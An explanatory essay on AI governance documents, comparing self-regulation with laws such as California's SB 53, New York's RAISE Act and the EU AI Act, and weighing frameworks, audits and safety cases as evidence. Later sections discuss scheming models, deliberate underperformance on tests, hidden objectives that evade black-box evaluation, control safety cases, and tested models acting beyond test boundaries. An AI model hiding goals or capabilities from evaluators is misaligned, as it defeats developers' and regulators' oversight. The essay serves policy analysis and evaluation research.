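# Self-regulation and mandated governance for AI developers: documentation as evidence of compliance

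## Self-regulation, mandated governance and what lies between them

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish policies on how they will test those models for danger, reports on the tests they ran, and descriptions of who in the company makes the decisions. Until 2025, publishing these documents was almost entirely voluntary. The European Union and California have since made part of it a legal requirement. Regulators, auditors and members of the public increasingly read the documents as evidence that a developer is controlling its risks.

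Debates over AI governance are usually between people who would leave it to developers and people who want the state to impose it. Other industries had the same debate long before AI. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) complained that it had become so repetitive that it bored officials. They argued that private and state regulation always occur together, and that the mixture is what needs study. This is also true of AI, where most current proposals fall somewhere between pure self-regulation and a wholly state-imposed system.

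### What developers write, and who answers for it

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most are built around what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call if-then commitments. The developer commits to apply stated safeguards, or stop, if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability. For instance, a developer might promise to tighten its security, restrict access to the model and monitor its use in real time if the model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.

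A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model. It gives test results, basic facts about training, known limitations and the safeguards in place. Without system cards, outsiders have little way to check whether a developer has kept the promises in its framework. The framework in turn helps readers interpret the system card, because it commits the developer in advance to treating certain results as bad.

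The internal governance structure is the set of people who are supposed to apply all this. A risk officer is a senior employee who runs the process and answers for it; Anthropic's policy gave the job to a Responsible Scaling Officer. A safety committee reads the test results and advises on release, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. Board oversight means that directors can question and overrule the executives. Internal auditors check whether their colleagues followed the procedure, and should report to the board rather than to the managers they check. The framework of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which also trains models, assigns responsibility according to each model's risk, scored from one to five. Engineering teams document the low scores themselves, a score of four needs approval from a business-unit leader, and a score of five needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's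 AI ethics committee.

Companies can be good at regulating themselves. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies. At one Australian drug plant, he found that the parent company's compliance group made unannounced visits twice a year, usually with three inspectors who stayed for over a week. The government's health department sent one inspector for one day a year, on a date the staff knew in advance. But he also warned that firms that are more capable of regulating themselves are not necessarily more willing to do so. They tend to act on recommendations that save money or cost nothing, and commonly ignore the expensive ones. Most of the case for legal mandates rests on the concern that companies able to regulate themselves may not be willing to.

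### Three questions

Phrases like "mandatory governance" run together three things that can vary separately:

- Must a governance document exist?
- Who decides its content?
- Who checks it?

Some documentation falls between self-regulation and mandated governance, as when a law requires a document but leaves almost all of its wording to the company, or when a company volunteers a document and invites outsiders to check it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012) divides any regulation into a regulator, a target, a type of command and a type of consequence. Ayres and Braithwaite divide the regulator's job into the roles of legislator, executive and judge. A firm may fill these roles itself by writing rules, monitoring its own conduct and punishing breaches, or the state may delegate only the rule-writing and keep the rest.

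Governments can even check models with very little to check them against. In 2026 the White House issued an executive order under which certain frontier developers may give the government limited access to their models before release, for national security and cybersecurity evaluation. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) objected that such review falls short of accountability, which usually also requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation. BBB National Programs is a self-regulation body and has an interest in the alternative it recommends. The distinction still seems right, because officials can learn a good deal from a model even if nobody has made any commitments about it.

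With the three questions in hand, the main types of regulation are fairly easy to define.

Self-regulation means that companies, individually or as an industry, write, apply and enforce their own rules. No law requires the documents they produce. When an industry association writes the rules and the government oversees or ratifies them, Ayres and Braithwaite call this coregulation.

A set standard is a requirement whose content comes from someone other than the regulated company, such as a legislature, a regulator or a standards body. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes two kinds by the stage of a company's work at which the rule applies. Technology-based rules prescribe the company's actions or equipment, while performance-based rules prescribe the result and leave the method open. For AI, *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) points to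 the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for the statistical properties of the data used to develop certain systems (Article 10) and bans some uses of AI (Article 5).

Management-based regulation applies earlier, at the planning stage. The law requires a company to plan, document and usually follow its own risk controls, but largely lets the company decide what those controls are. A typical rule requires firms to identify hazards, choose measures against them, monitor whether the measures work and correct what goes wrong.

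The literature has several names for this. Coglianese and Lazer list "enforced self-regulation", "mandated self-regulation" and "reflexive" regulation as close relatives of their own term, "management-based regulation", and Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, adds "meta-regulation". The names are not quite interchangeable. In Braithwaite's original scheme for enforced self-regulation, each company writes rules for its own circumstances, citizens' groups comment on them, and an agency either approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Breaking the approved rules is then an offence. The company's compliance director must also tell the agency whenever management overrules the compliance staff, and failing to do so is a crime. Management-based regulation is a broader category, because approval is optional. American meat processors, for example, must write and follow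 a plan for controlling contamination. They need no prior approval, though inspectors can later find the plan inadequate. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires even less, since firms must produce a plan for using less of them but need not carry it out.

| | Must a document exist? | Who decides its content? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | No. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023 with no law requiring one. | The company. NVIDIA devised its own five-point risk score. | The company, or someone it invites. NVIDIA sends its riskiest models to a committee. |
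| Management-based regulation | Yes. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. | The company, on subjects the law lists. Under SB 53 a developer chooses its own danger thresholds. | The company first, with the state behind it. California's attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. |
| Set standard | Usually, as proof of compliance. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. | The state or a standards body. Article 10 of the AI Act sets criteria for training data. | A regulator or a body it approves. National authorities in the EU can fine a company for a use of AI that Article 5 bans. |

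The line between the two lower rows is blurry. Massachusetts asks firms for little more than a good-faith effort to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The federal rule on chemical accidents also relies on company plans, but it lists eight matters that the operating instructions must cover, from initial start-up to emergency shutdown, and requires refresher training at least every three years. If a legislature keeps adding items to such a list, it eventually writes the plan itself. Coglianese and Lazer treat the choice of how much to specify as the central difficulty of design. Inspectors cannot tell whether a company has complied with vague requirements, but detailed ones remove the flexibility that was the reason for choosing this method.

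Laws that only require disclosure are also hard to classify. Coglianese and Lazer sort them by purpose. A duty to publish test results has disclosure as its goal if it is meant to help customers choose better, but it is an elementary form of management-based regulation if the legislature wants to make managers face their own risks. A legal requirement to publish system cards could serve either purpose, and its supporters probably want both.

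According to Coglianese and Lazer, a regulator that can easily measure the harm can set a performance standard and let firms work out how to meet it. If the firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can prescribe the technology. Neither approach works well when the harm is hard to measure and the firms differ or change quickly. The remaining option is the middle row, where the regulator makes firms use their own superior knowledge. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is such a case, because the systems differ in their construction, training and use, and all of these keep changing. The argument is stronger for general-purpose models than for narrow tools. Coglianese and Crum concede that regulators could use the standard brake test for a car's AI-assisted brakes.

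### From pledges to statutes

The voluntary period began in earnest in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models internally and externally before release, to protect the files that contain a trained model, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. More companies joined that September. No inspector was assigned to check compliance, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September, and OpenAI followed with its framework in December.

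In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 developers from several countries went further and promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. This was still self-regulation, since governments hosted the event but the companies made the promises, though outsiders could at least look for the promised documents. In a parallel process for Chinese developers, the AI Industry Alliance of China released pledges by 17 companies in December 2024 and updated them the following year.

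In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues compared twelve published frameworks from signatories of the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act or do AI research autonomously. Beyond that they differ. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had adequate safeguards. Meta ruled out releasing a "high" risk model and promised to stop developing a "critical" one. xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. Cohere put more weight on ordinary harms, such as discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Hardly any of the twelve frameworks give a number for the risk the company will accept, although this is routine in aviation and nuclear power. This is roughly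 what one would expect when each company decides for itself what its framework contains. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether the companies kept their commitments, and the research they cite shows that earlier voluntary commitments were kept unevenly.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, while companies were still writing their own frameworks. In 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may follow to show compliance with the Act. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. The Code combines self-regulation with mandated governance. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's underlying duties are mandatory, and the safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires signatories to write their own frameworks.

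California reached a similar result more slowly. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) backed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers must publish more and outside evaluators and whistleblowers get enough protection to test what developers publish. Three months after the report appeared, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. The report also noted similar bills pending in New York and Illinois, and both states have since passed laws.

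### A voluntary framework that becomes binding

Suppose a company wrote a safety framework in 2023, when no law required one, and a later statute obliges the company to follow it. It is unclear whether this counts as self-regulation, because the company chose all of the framework's wording but is now legally bound by it.

Judged by the three questions, this is fairly clearly management-based regulation, even if the document's text has not changed since 2023. The document must now exist, the company still decides its content, and the state can punish a breach. The type of governance depends on the legal arrangement around a document and may not be apparent from its text. Two companies could publish identical frameworks, but if only one were large enough for SB 53 to apply, only that company would have a statutory duty to follow its framework.

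Even the smaller company is under some legal constraint, so the distinction between self-regulation and mandated governance is not sharp. American consumer law already forbids deceptive claims, and BBB National Programs points to actions by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, over unsubstantiated claims about AI products. A developer that published a framework it had no intention of following might in principle face the same treatment. But that law would punish the deception without requiring the company to have a framework or to keep one.

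In a harder version of the case, the law enforces whatever a company has written but does not require it to write anything. Coglianese and Lazer's model of a firm's incentives suggests that this would backfire. In the model, a firm first decides whether to plan, knowing what planning costs (*C*) and what it expects to gain from carrying out the plan (*E(M)*). Once it has planned, it learns the true gain (*M*) and decides whether to carry out the plan. If *E(M)* exceeds *C* and *M* turns out positive, the firm does both without any law. If *E(M)* is less than *C* but *M* would be positive, the state need only force the firm to plan, because the firm will then carry out the plan for its own benefit. If *E(M)* exceeds *C* but *M* turns out negative, the firm plans willingly but then shelves the plan, so the state must force it to carry the plan out. If *E(M)* is less than *C* and *M* would be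 negative, the state must require both. Coglianese and Lazer think this last case is the most common.

But forcing firms to carry out what their planning recommends can deter them from planning. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. Planning then has an expected value of $100,000, so the firm will plan if doing so costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning reveals something useful only to the public, which the state will force the firm to carry out at a cost of $2 million. The expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the firm does not plan. A developer in that position would do best to publish no framework, or one so vague that the developer could never breach it.

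SB 53 closes the first of those escapes by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. It is enforced self-regulation in both of Ayres and Braithwaite's senses of "enforced", because the state requires the firm to regulate itself and can enforce the rules the firm writes. But it lacks the step between writing and enforcement, in which an agency reviews the rules and can send them back. In Braithwaite's design, that review kept the rules above a legal minimum. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them, so a developer can still write itself easier rules.

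## What a governance document can prove

A developer that obeys SB 53 will have a safety framework on its website. Readers might take that framework as evidence for any of four claims, and each claim needs its own kind of support:

- A control exists. Policy text can show this, together with signs that somebody has the job of carrying it out.
- The control is well designed. This takes a design rationale, which explains why the control would prevent or catch the harm if people carried it out properly.
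- People followed it. This takes a compliance record, meaning logs, test results and signed decisions that date from the time of the work.
- It works. This takes outcome data on how often the control caught what it should have caught, and how often it missed.

Auditors of company accounts have long distinguished a control's design from its operation, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, requires them to test each separately. Under its standard *AS 2201*, a control has design effectiveness if it would prevent or detect serious errors when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if such people actually operate it that way. The standard also ranks the methods of testing controls, from weakest to strongest, as asking staff, watching them work, inspecting the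 relevant documents and performing the control again. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. Reading a company's published framework is not much better than asking, since the reader learns only what the company chose to write.

In accounting, an auditor who is satisfied with a control's design and operation can more or less stop there, because accountants know from long experience how controls such as requiring two signatures on every payment work in practice. Nobody has comparable experience with tests for dangerous AI capabilities, so showing that these tests work requires separate evidence.

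### One commitment, four claims

It is easy to show that a company has made a commitment such as "test every major model for cyber capability before release". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks, and cybersecurity is one of the three categories it covers. But turning a promise into a control also requires a set of tests, people to run them and somebody with the authority to delay a launch.

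*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the material a reviewer might use into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it carries out those intentions. Operational sources include staff interviews and end-to-end walkthroughs of a process, and technical sources include system logs, raw test results and the model itself. The paper puts system cards and blog posts in the structural tier, which gives the least assurance, so that tier contains nearly everything the public can read.

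To judge the design of the cyber-testing commitment, a reader would need to know what makes a model "major", since a company could describe a large upgrade as minor. The reader would also need to know how the tests work. OpenAI (2026) explained in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that some cyber tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying capability. This is sensible, because a tester who leaves the safeguards on may mistake refusal for inability. But it also creates a risk that the model will act beyond the test's intended boundaries. In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models did so.

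The words "before release" may also be a design flaw. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A model that can break into computer systems could do so from the developer's own network well before launch, so a company could follow this commitment perfectly and still test too late.

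Evidence that people followed the commitment is harder to find. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported two of OpenAI's published scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest where solvers look for hidden pieces of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. These figures are decent evidence that OpenAI tested two models. Proving that it tested every major model before release would require a complete list of releases with a dated test for each, and a single untested release would disprove the claim.

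Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out that outsiders cannot confirm that the system in a lab's safety assessment is the one they are using, or that the test transcript is complete. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) contrasts this with operating systems, whose components normally each have a hash value, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute and compare.

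A full compliance record would cover the decision as well as the test. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI reaches that decision. A capability report assesses whether the model has reached a threshold. A safeguards report sets out the ways the model could cause severe harm and the controls against each. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The system card condenses all this, so a reader may see the outcome without the reasoning behind it. However, an auditor who knows the process can ask for each document by name.

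Occasionally a company publishes something it would be unlikely to publish if it had ignored its own rules. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the higher "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. Without those tests, it would have had nothing to announce. However, the announcement also advertised a powerful product and concerned only one model.

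Checking whether the commitment works would require comparing the rating a model received before release with what it did afterwards. Relevant evidence would include whether attackers used a supposedly harmless model for things the tests had suggested it could not do, and whether outside testers got it to do more than the company had. A year without a disaster proves little, because severe attacks are rare and the tests may have missed a capability that nobody happened to misuse. In Astra's case, the tests showed a large advance but not which side of the threshold the model was on.

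Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company does what its framework says, from adequacy reviews, which ask whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risk. A developer with a weak cyber test could pass a compliance review every year. Some of this difficulty comes from making promises checkable. In one example, they translate the objective of keeping a document that argues for a model's safety accurate after deployment into five yes-or-no controls, including two staff members who monitor the document, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A company could meet all five while the document was badly out of date.

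### How far a document should change a reader's mind

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer follows its own framework. A developer that follows it would publish it with probability 0.95, and one that does not would publish it with probability 0.90, since publishing is cheap and looks good. The reader's new estimate is

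0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.57 / 0.93 ≈ 61%.

The table repeats the calculation for reports by two auditors, one independent and one compliant (inclined to give the client the answer it wants). Every row starts again from 60%.

| Evidence (illustrative) | Probability if the developer follows its framework | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
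| Published framework | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 61% |
| Clean report, independent auditor | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 87% |
| Clean report, compliant auditor | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 64% |
| Critical report, compliant auditor | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 27% |

A governance framework, however long or thoughtful, is weak evidence that a developer is careful, because a careless developer could produce one almost as easily. An audit is far stronger evidence if the auditor does not depend on the client's goodwill. Even when the auditor does depend on it, any faults it reports are useful evidence, because such an auditor would rarely criticize the client without cause.

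The depth of the audit matters as well as the auditor's character. In the "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads structural documents and grades the framework's commitments as they stand, and the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place. A careless company could pass about as easily as a careful one, so even a scrupulous reviewer's approval would leave the estimate close to 60%. All these figures concern only whether the developer follows its framework, and even an 87% chance that it does is compatible with the framework doing no good.

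If the law requires publication, careful and careless developers both publish with probability close to 1, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and the estimate stays at 60%. The mandate removes a signal that, in this example, moved the estimate by only one percentage point.

The law can improve what the documents contain. California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, which holds the main duties of SB 53, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Readers can then compare companies' answers. A company must describe and justify any redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator may later be able to read what was withheld from the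 public.

Comparisons between companies are limited while each company chooses its own definitions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and run its own evaluations. But developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For the cyber-testing commitment, this would amount to requiring a design rationale.

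The law can also make a developer's statements stronger evidence by punishing false ones. SB 53 forbids a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework. Suppose, again for illustration, that a developer that followed its framework would state with probability 0.95 that it had run its cyber tests on time, and that one that did not would say the same with probability 0.80 if lying went unpunished. The statement would then raise the reader's estimate that the developer followed its framework from 60% to 64%. If the threat of punishment cut the 0.80 to 0.40, the same statement would raise the estimate from 60% to 78%.

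SB 53 is unlikely to have a similar effect. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, while the strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. One maximum penalty is therefore no more than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, and the embarrassment of a public case would probably hurt it more than the fine.

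### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a top-level claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Critics then look for defeaters, which are reasons a step in the argument might fail. Readers of frameworks and system cards often have to work out for themselves how test scores support the claim that a system is safe. In a safety case, the developer has to write that reasoning down, which makes it much easier to challenge.

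Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises. The first is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness is roughly an understanding of what it is and the setting it is running in. The second is that tests indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

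*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside team's search for flaws in the safety case, which took about four person-months. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit but found problems at nearly every level. The published version did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether the claim covered the bare model or the model with tools and memory. It also left unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

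The reviewers also challenged the premise about stealth with historical examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code and lost over $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken orders. Nobody in either case was acting stealthily. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the idea that ordinary oversight stops people from doing severe harm, but Knight Capital is a poor one because its loss fell below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they bear only indirectly on what a scheming model would need.

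The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them, the same comparison as in the Bayesian example. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model does poorly on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. They declined to give numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The same caution applies to any real attempt at the calculation in the table.

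A safety case can still become a formality, as has happened in aviation. Barrett and colleagues warn that it is useful only where people treat it as a way to understand the risk rather than a document to hand in.

### Whether behavioural tests can support the claims

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) criticise the tests that governance documents rely on. They argue that laws and codes increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and has only limited capacity for catastrophe, while developers mostly respond with behavioural evidence, meaning records of what the model did when testers prompted it. In their view, these records cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none.

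In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is 1, so even a thousand clean tests do not change the estimate. Seth and Sankarapu call the resulting assurance "fragile". A safety claim can be true and still be fragile. It is fragile if independent parties cannot reproducibly check it, or if the evidence does not support the inference from the test results to the developer's claim.

The argument does not apply to every claim. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, or put bounds on its bias. For example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score of 76% on hacking puzzles shows that it could solve such puzzles. A low score would be more ambiguous, because the model might have been unable to solve them or might have held back.

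Two theoretical papers support this asymmetry. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes that behavioural tests put a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound unless the model cooperates. A model can imitate a weaker one perfectly if it can draw every distinction its evaluator draws. If it misses some of them, exhaustive testing will reveal that. An evaluator that draws finer distinctions can therefore help even where pushing the model harder does not.

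*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) deals with models whose bad behaviour depends on some internal condition that is rare in testing and common in use. If an evaluator runs *m* tests, each with a chance *ε* of triggering the condition, the expected number of triggers is *mε*. When that number is small, no evaluator who sees only outputs can reliably estimate the risk. With 1,000 tests and a 1 in 10,000 chance each time, *mε* is 0.1, and there is a 90% chance that the evaluator never sees the behaviour. These are worst-case results, so they show that a model could pass undetected but not how many real models would.

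The reasoning about tests seems right, but the premise about what governance demands is weaker, at least for California. Seth and Sankarapu read SB 53 as requiring claims about the absence of hidden objectives, but the statute never mentions hidden objectives. The closest provision requires developers to describe how they assess and manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A developer can describe those procedures truthfully without proving anything about the model's inner goals.

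Their method of scoring laws has a related problem. They define an "audit gap" as the difference between the access a law's accepted evidence assumes and the access independent checkers can get. By their own account, SB 53 accepts test results and documents, which checkers can already handle, yet they give it their worst rating because they read claims about hidden objectives into it. They also wrongly say that SB 53 has no civil penalties. SB 53 was one of only four instruments, out of 21, that they checked against the primary text, so the other 17 ratings deserve some caution.

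The argument is more damaging to claims that developers make voluntarily. In its scheming case, Google DeepMind relies on behavioural tests to claim that its model is unable to scheme. Barrett and colleagues independently objected that the case offered no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed.

Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. They cite work in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They propose a voluntary trial in which independent checkers reproduce such results in a secure computing environment, along with experiments that alter the model's internal activity and comparisons from before and after safety training. They concede that these methods are immature and that a developer could train a model to look good on a probe.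 Moreover, researchers can measure a probe's success only on deception they already know about.

A developer can also argue that its monitoring and restrictions would contain a model even if it had hidden objectives, which avoids having to show that it has none. Researchers call this a control safety case. Testers can check the claim directly by trying as hard as they can to get harmful behaviour past the safeguards. Seth and Sankarapu reply that whether a model can be contained is a separate question from whether it has hidden objectives, and that control limits the risk only while the safeguards hold. They are right, but SB 53's requirements concern mitigations and oversight, so evidence about control fits the law better than evidence about a model's inner goals.

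### Models used only inside the company

Developers increasingly use their most capable models to do AI research, write training code and generate training data, sometimes before the public knows the models exist. A system card published at release may come too late to provide useful information about this internal use. California's SB 53 covers part of the gap. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public does not automatically see the summaries, and the law does not specify what they should contain. Companies can also read their duties narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with California's law and the EU's AI Act in mind, applies its risk process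 to models deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes questions in four categories to fill this gap. On capabilities, developers would report how internal models differ from public ones and what share of the company's internal computing the internal models use. On usage, they would report which tasks the models do and whether they typically run for seconds, hours or days without human steering. On safety mitigations, they would describe their monitoring and their attempts to defeat it. On governance, they would disclose which uses they prohibit, roughly how many employees have access and what happens when a model misbehaves.

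Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. The public would get a high-level version, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details that could help a thief or a competitor. Charnock and colleagues admit that disclosure has drawbacks. News that a rival has shifted computing power to internal research could speed up a race, and a company that must publish its findings may prefer not to investigate closely.

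For companies that find the full list too much, they pick out four priorities:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and how would it respond?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- Which safety mitigations are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about human review is the best of these because answering it requires a number from a compliance record. Answers to the questions about monitoring and mitigations mostly show that controls exist. The shortlist leaves out how the company has stress-tested its safeguards, the question on the full list that bears most directly on whether the controls work. This is presumably because the answer could be embarrassing or help an attacker, but a regulator receiving a confidential report should probably ask for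 it first.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify any of these reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later count against them. This seems optimistic, since the record only counts against a company if somebody discovers the truth, and outsiders cannot normally test a model that is only used internally. Giving outsiders direct access provides more convincing evidence. Charnock and colleagues describe how a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks of internal use.

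## When the law makes a company's own rules binding

By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had enacted laws that require the largest AI developers to write down how they manage severe risks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois duty to publish a framework does not begin until 2028. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them.

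The three state laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls a core template, and long passages are identical. New York's first version, the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was different. She objected at the time that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote it to resemble California's law, and she signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds a similar pattern among state bills generally, with the most demanding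 proposals failing and those that mirrored what companies already did becoming law. That probably explains why all three states settled on the safety framework, a document that AI companies invented.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same thresholds as California | Developers of general-purpose models; the safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
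| What they must write | A framework, a report on each released model, summaries of internal-use assessments | The same, plus a registration statement | The same, plus a registration statement; from 2028, an outside audit report | Under the Code, a framework and a detailed report on each model |
| Who decides the content | The developer, on ten listed subjects | The developer, "in detail", on the same ten subjects; a state office can make rules | The developer, on the same ten subjects | The developer, within more specific instructions |
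| Who receives it | The public; the Office of Emergency Services gets internal-use summaries | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets internal-use summaries | The public; the state emergency agency gets internal-use summaries | The EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
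| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### How SB 53 works, step by step

Coverage under SB 53 depends first on how much computation was used to train a model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law does not cover a model below the computing threshold, however capable it is. From 2027, the state's Department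 of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions.

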